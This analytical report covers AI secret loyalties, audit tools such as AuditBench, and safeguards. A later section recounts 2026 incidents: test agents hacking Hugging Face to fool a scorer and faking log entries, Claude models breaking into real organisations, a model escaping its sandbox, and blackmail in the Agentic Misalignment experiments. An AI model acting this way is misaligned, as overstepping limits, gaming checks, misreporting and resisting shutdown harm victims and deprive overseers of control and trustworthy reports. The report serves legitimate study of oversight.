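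In McMahon and Slantchev's model, the ruler does better to hire the most competent general available and limit the general's resources than to hire an incompetent one, who would waste them. The equivalent with AI would be to buy the best system but restrict what it can control, for instance by keeping it away from weapons. This works less well if a more capable system is also better at hiding its loyalties.

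Guards can also fail a ruler by doing nothing. Paine argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime and so have little reason to save the ruler from an uprising. An AI company that expected to keep its contract under the next government would have little reason to save him either. It could stop supporting its systems during a crisis, even if it had never given them a secret loyalty.

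### What audits can find

Researchers have built models with hidden aims to study them. According to Kwon and colleagues, open models can already have secret loyalties that auditors miss when they can only question the model. Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that tests from outside the model mostly missed a narrow secret loyalty, while checks of the training data revealed it. A government that buys a finished model will rarely see its training data, so it may miss such a loyalty.

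*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI auditor could detect hidden behaviours in 56 models. Each model had one of 14 such behaviours, which included flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret geopolitical loyalties, and was unlikely to disclose it. The auditor investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. When the auditor could only chat with the model, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% with the best extra tool, which used another AI model to produce a wide variety of test prompts.

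A well-funded audit could probably do better, because this auditor was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, working within a strict limit. But it was also told there was something to find and given ten guesses, advantages a real auditor lacks. The best tool's advantage largely disappeared on the models hardest to audit.

Repeating the audit would help, but perhaps not very much. Five runs would find the hidden behaviour 89% of the time if each had an independent 35.5% chance of success, but the auditor found some behaviours much more easily than others. Using only chat, it identified one involving animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but one involving deference to users in only 17 of 64. Repetition helps least with the behaviours that are hardest to find, and a loyalty that matters only in a rare crisis could well be one of them.

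All 56 models had hidden behaviors, so the results don't show how often the auditor would wrongly flag a model without one. False alarms could be as much of a problem here as they are in the search for dissidents. If one model in 100 had a secret loyalty, and an audit caught 58% of these but wrongly flagged 5% of the others, only about one in ten flagged models would actually have a secret loyalty. A ruler who acted on these results might dismiss several honest suppliers before finding a dishonest one.

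Today's models probably couldn't serve a hidden master very well. Banerjee and Aarne say the models lack the awareness, intelligence and independence to scheme for someone across many situations. But simpler tampering is already possible. In 2025, a security researcher working alone put a hidden weakness into DeepSeek's R1 model that let users get around its safety rules. So tampering with a major model doesn't always take a government, although this weakness didn't make R1 loyal to anyone.

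### Whom the safeguards protect

Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to set rules against misuse, have their models audited for secret loyalties and share access to their best systems. Another common proposal is separation of duties, which means no one person can make an important change alone. This can protect a ruler from his AI suppliers as well as protecting the public from the ruler.

| Safeguard | Protection for the public | Protection for the ruler |
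|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Can expose AI built to obey one leader | Can expose AI that serves someone else |
| Published rules for model behaviour | Let people check whether the AI should refuse illegal orders | Give his staff a standard to test the AI against |
| Shared access | Stops one group from having abilities nobody else has | Lets other officials check what the AI tells him |
| Separation of duties | Stops a leader from changing the AI alone | Stops an engineer from changing the AI alone |

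The interests of the ruler and the public conflict most over audits. An ambitious ruler would want to remove secret loyalties to other people, but may want AI that is openly loyal to him. Auditors who report only to him could help him make sure that his AI obeys nobody else, which would protect him but leave the public worse off. An audit protects the public only if a court, a parliament or somebody else who can restrain the ruler also sees the results, and if the auditors check whether the AI would refuse an illegal order from him.

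Shared access mainly protects the public, and a ruler who wants an advantage over his rivals has reason to oppose it. But people could misuse a system that is good at hacking or designing weapons. Giving access only to a parliamentary committee and the courts' own experts would provide much of the protection with less risk of misuse.

Separation of duties works only if it applies to the people at the top. Banerjee notes that senior executives can get around security and monitoring that would stop a junior engineer. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a summary of the paper by Kwon and colleagues, proposes access rules that bind executives too. It also warns against relying entirely on monitoring. A good monitor could limit a disloyal model to small, subtle actions, but someone with access to the training process might also tamper with the monitor. Tools for checking a model should therefore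 come from people who had no part in building it.

Banerjee and Aarne examine four kinds of defence against hidden loyalties: securing the computers used for training, checking the training data, auditing the finished model and monitoring it in use. They consider all four significantly underdeveloped and doubt that companies will fix this without government help.

### Reasons to doubt the danger

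There is no known case of an AI-enabled coup. Kwon and colleagues mention a widely used model that regularly consulted one person's views before answering some political questions. This matches Grok's searches for Elon Musk's opinions, but those searches weren't secret. The lack of cases is good evidence that the danger is small today, but much weaker evidence about the future, because AI that could replace an army doesn't exist yet. McMahon and Slantchev cite 260 coups between 1919 and 2004, so plenty of people have wanted to seize power.

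Building a leading model also involves many people, any of whom might notice tampering and report it. This is a strong objection now, but it may get weaker. Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude writes more than 90% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. Automated monitors there flag about 100,000 records of AI agents' work each week, and people review about 50 of those, or roughly one in a million of all the records. Pistillo and colleagues are concerned about AI that acts on its own, but fewer human witnesses would also help a human plotter. People still set the direction of research and make the big decisions, such as whether to release a model, but they may not notice tampering if they rely on AI summaries of the work.

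Comparing rival AI systems' answers could help a ruler catch bad advice, and might also expose a disloyal model. Banerjee argues that this should work better against secret loyalties than against mistakes that all models share, because one plotter is unlikely to have infiltrated every company. Rulers have similarly balanced the army with separate forces, such as a presidential guard. Erica De Bruin's research, introduced in Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D'état*, found that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who do this, although it may have downsides.

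But comparing models won't expose a disloyal one in advance if it behaves like the others until a crisis. The method also needs several companies with comparable models, and Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull well ahead.

Defenders have some other advantages. Auditors can test whether a system is loyal to particular people. Banerjee estimates that only about 25 people are high priorities for testing, or 500 to 2,000 if the list includes every insider with access to training. A company could also dismiss and prosecute an employee caught tampering, which would make a second attempt much harder. That would be less effective against a foreign intelligence service, which could send someone else.

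Finally, institutions may resist. Generals, judges and civil servants have good reason to oppose a plan to replace them with machines that obey the president, and they would probably have years to do so. They would have less warning of a secret loyalty, because they might welcome a system that seems to obey the law. They could still insist on keeping enough soldiers under human command to defeat the automated forces. A ruler who feared his suppliers more than his officers would have reason to agree, since those soldiers would also protect him if the machines turned out to serve someone else.

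## AI agents that act against their developers' instructions

An AI system can harm its controllers even if nobody has given it a secret loyalty. In this fourth route, a developer trains a system to do something useful, but the system does something the developer didn't want, and the developer suffers some of the damage. This happened several times in 2026, mostly during tests, and the companies involved published unusually detailed accounts.

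### Why winning a race may not bring control

Governments and companies race to build powerful AI because they expect the winner to be able to use it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion on this into three camps. The dominance camp expects whoever first builds superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) to be able to overpower everyone else. The extinction camp mostly agrees about how quickly AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but expects people to lose control of it. The replacement camp expects AI to take over much human work, but expects neither of these outcomes.

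To illustrate the dominance view, Amadori and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote that "whoever controls superintelligence" would quite possibly have enough power to seize control from forces without superintelligence. This assumes that somebody controls the superintelligence, which the extinction camp disputes.

One reason to doubt that assumption is that developers mostly train agents by rewarding results, which are easier to check than methods. If an agent gets the right result by cheating and nobody notices, it earns the same reward, and training makes it more likely to cheat again. Researchers call this reward hacking. In an old example, an AI playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the course. That harmed nobody, but an agent that can break into computers may attack somebody else's network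 to raise its score, and a more capable agent could do more damage there.

The best-known proponents of this view are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that today's training methods can't reliably give an AI the aims its makers intend. If they are right, it makes little difference which country or company wins the AI race. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they expect people to keep control by familiar means such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access.

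Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, qualify the first argument. Even if AI's abilities grow faster than people's ability to control it, control may still be adequate, because existing safeguards may be stronger than they currently need to be. The paper also points out that a capable AI need not seek power or resist being stopped.

A leader who accepts only part of the extinction camp's argument can still have a reason to slow down. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country developing AI carefully has a 40% chance of finishing first and a 90% chance of controlling the result if it does. Its overall chance of controlling the winning system is 36%. If it hurries, it might have a 60% chance of finishing first but only a 50% chance of controlling the result if it does, which gives 30%. In this example, hurrying would improve its odds only if the chance of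 control stayed above 60%. The calculation leaves out what a rival's uncontrolled AI might do to the country.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had to break into a target program and retrieve secret text. It was instructed to use one specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. OpenAI meant the agents to be isolated from each other and the internet.

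*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents shared an unauthorised message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there in less than a week. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board.

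The trouble began with tasks that couldn't be solved as instructed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved.

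Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the secret text for any task without breaking into the target. But they had read a published paper about the test and concluded that an automated scorer would check their methods and disqualify them. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked so they could fool it, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's scorer didn't check methods, so the agents could have passed without the attack by submitting the text they already had.

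Hugging Face was the main victim. The agents ran their own commands on dozens of its servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and copied some private test data into a public collection. The company reported the break-in to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive later said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

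OpenAI's agents also harmed the company itself. Their heavy use of an internal service had already caused an outage on 4 July, and later that month agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data or its products.

More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack took part. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unauthorised or unethical, then joined it anyway. A few refused, and some tried to stop others from transferring private data. One agent paused over whether to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but carried on after another agent posted "GO", treating that as permission.

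The agents also researched ways to falsify records of their actions, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained faked entries. These were small, obvious tests, and in the cases the investigators saw, the target was the automated scorer. Greenblatt (2026) says that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information. The investigators spent only six days on site and couldn't question the internal model. They had so many transcripts to read that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They acknowledge that they might not have noticed if it had misled them. One reader of the LessWrong copy of the report criticised OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent inquiry. He wanted the kind of access that American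 air-crash investigators get. Still, OpenAI didn't pay the investigators, and their findings are unflattering to the company.

### Three break-ins by Claude models

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July it reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs. The earliest cases dated from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the incidents.

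Anthropic's instructions differed from OpenAI's. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access and should find a secret hidden on another machine. It set no limits on where to look. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company running the tests, the machines were connected to the internet. The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real.

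| Model | What happened | Response to signs that it was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took login details and reached several hundred rows of data at a company that shared its name with the fictional target | Recognised that the systems were real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used a security company's login details to get further into its systems | Considered that this might be real, then decided it was still a simulation |
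| Internal test model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic is cautiously encouraged by the last row because that model was the newest. But the two newer models had only one case each, and the scenarios differed, so the order could easily be a coincidence. The two victims Anthropic had reached by then hadn't noticed the break-ins on their own.

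Anthropic thinks these incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. Anthropic sells the models and so benefits from this explanation, but it is mostly persuasive, because someone who has been told that everything she sees is an exercise may reasonably treat a realistic target as part of it. The explanation is less persuasive for Opus 4.7, which continued in all four of its runs after recognising that the company was real. In two of those runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

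### Government websites and a second pause

In the autumn, Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI agents gathering information from American government websites that summer had gone beyond what people asked of them. At the Department of Education, agents found developer keys to government data, though they collected only public information. Other agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being told to. Neither agency reported a loss of private data. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department site, but OpenAI hadn't confirmed this.

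Anthropic disclosed in October that one of its models had sent the Philadelphia police a false homicide report in July, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). The victim was the police force, which may have had to investigate a crime that never happened.

On 20 September, during training, an OpenAI research model got out of a restricted environment and gained limited access to the internet. The Press Trust of India reported that the model had queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused the training of its most capable models. The incident came weeks after OpenAI tightened its controls in response to the July attack. Nobody has reported harm to an outside organisation.

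OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found further weaknesses, which OpenAI repaired before training resumed on 1 October. In a statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, OpenAI said that the tests found no internet route that agents "could trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit.

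By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Unauthorised activity could include something as minor as reposting a public document, so the agents did not necessarily break into all of these organisations.

### What the incidents cost the developers

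The clearest consequences for OpenAI were delays. After the July attack, it paused one kind of training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer. The September pause lasted 11 days. According to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

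The known costs are small by comparison. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that experts estimate OpenAI spent $4 million to $15 million on computing to investigate the July attack. OpenAI's new controls also increased the computing needed for parts of training by an average of 20%. This could become much more expensive because it is an ongoing cost.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating the AI industry. It sent OpenAI and Anthropic information demands of more than 50 pages each, and on 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public that same day, and warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models. By early November, the FTC had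 taken no formal action against either company.

Senator Josh Hawley opened his own inquiry into OpenAI in September. In November, California's attorney general sued the company over reports that its models had carried out cyberattacks on their own. Two days later, Arizona's attorney general announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other AI companies over apparent intrusions into banks by AI agents, according to 24 Chasa's *Аризона разследва OpenAI заради опасения от атаки на техни ботове срещу банки*, a Bulgarian report based on Reuters. She did not name any banks, and the investigation may not lead to charges.

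The companies have kept growing despite all this. Axios reported in September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's recurring revenue was close to $70 billion a year. If so, $15 million is about two hours' revenue. A source told Reuters that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

OpenAI also released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, during the second pause, and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. It launched two GPT-6.2 models in November and plans to retire GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT on 23 December, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026). Some users were upset to lose GPT-5.6, even though one of its versions had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

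So these controllers have been harmed, but they have been able to repair or pay for the damage. That could change if a court found them liable for what their agents did, or if an agent caused damage too great for a company to repair or pay for.

### Blackmail in a controlled experiment

It is hard to tell from an incident why an AI agent acted as it did. Experiments can help because researchers can vary one condition at a time. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, the best-known of these experiments, was published in June 2025 and tested 16 models from several developers.

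In its main scenario, a model ran the email system of an invented company. It learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%. In another scenario, models leaked confidential documents to a competitor. Some models acted against the company when they faced replacement, even if the company's plans didn't conflict with their assigned goal. Others did so when the plans conflicted with their goal, even if they weren't going to be replaced. When there was neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict, the models almost never misbehaved. Directly telling them not to do such things reduced the behaviour but didn't eliminate it.

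Critics reasonably call the scenario contrived. The emails put the affair and the shutdown side by side, left the model few options besides blackmail, and read a little like a story building towards it. Anthropic acknowledged much of this and said it knew of no such behaviour in real use. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared research of this kind to early attempts to teach apes language. They criticised the research for relying on anecdotes, often lacking good controls, and describing what models do in terms of human motives.

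In another version of the test, Claude Opus 4 stated in its reasoning whether it thought the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was being tested. This is evidence against the theory that the model was playing along with an obvious test. But the model's statements may not reflect what caused its behaviour, and the researchers didn't control which runs were in each group.

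Newer models do much better. Anthropic reported in 2026 that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had blackmailed anyone in this test. The improvement is encouraging, but it may be partly due to models recognizing a well-known test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often wrote that it was probably being tested, and when researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with recognizing tests, it behaved somewhat worse in some of them.

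The July attack also shows that good behavior in one scenario may be weak evidence of how agents will behave in another. The agents had impossible tasks and a strong tendency to keep trying, but they weren't facing replacement, and nobody had given them a goal that conflicted with the company's.

### Ordinary failures or early warnings

Much of the evidence supports reading these as ordinary engineering failures that people found and corrected. OpenAI ran the July test without many of the safeguards it uses for customers. When it later repeated this kind of test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software around the model, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also ran the July test without its monitoring system, which it says would have raised the alarm more than a day before agents got into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks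 before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed several earlier signs, and that one internal team had seen an agent using an unauthorised message board in late May.

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson went further in September, saying the logs showed systems following instructions rather than acting on their own. That description fits Anthropic's cases fairly well, since Claude had been told to break into something and had no limits on where to look. But it doesn't fit what happened in July, when the agents used methods that their instructions had ruled out.

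The other reading is that the incidents are early evidence of a future loss of control. One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the July attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". OpenAI also calls it a warning shot, although that description makes its products sound powerful.

The strongest evidence for this reading is that the problem came back after repairs. OpenAI rebuilt the service that agents had misused in early July, but within about a day agents had found another way to communicate and reach the internet. It tightened its controls again in August, but a model got out in September. A misconfigured machine also does not fully explain the problem. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised communication both became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model, and that training had reinforced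 the cheating. This is what we would expect if the argument about rewarding results is right.

People won't necessarily lose control of AI agents that act against their developers' instructions. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al., February 2026) judged that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed to escape human control. An AI would have to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and stop people from taking countermeasures. It would also need a tendency to use those abilities against its controllers, and enough access to the outside world to do so.

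The July agents showed the first two abilities to some degree. They avoided detection for days, though largely because nobody was watching, and they kept up joint projects that no single agent could have managed, though most of these were aimed at passing a test. OpenAI's account contains no sign of the third ability. Many of the agents stopped at the same time on 12 July, probably because some outside process ended their runs, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI then shut down the remaining tests and quarantined the internal model.

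The ability to oversee agents probably deserves the closest attention. In October, METR and Redwood Research, the organisations behind the July investigation, reported a weakness that could have let OpenAI's agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has repaired every such weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not checked the repairs. The view that these failures are an engineering problem depends on people finding them in time to correct them, and it would become much weaker if agents learned to hide them.

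Future incidents could also help distinguish the two readings. If these were ordinary failures, serious incidents should become rarer per million hours of agent work, even as agents become more capable. If control is falling behind, incidents should become more frequent or do more damage despite the repairs. Developers could publish the figures needed to check this, including how many agents they ran and how many incidents an outside reviewer confirmed. The total number of incidents would be misleading on its own, because companies are running more agents and searching harder for misbehaviour than they were before July.
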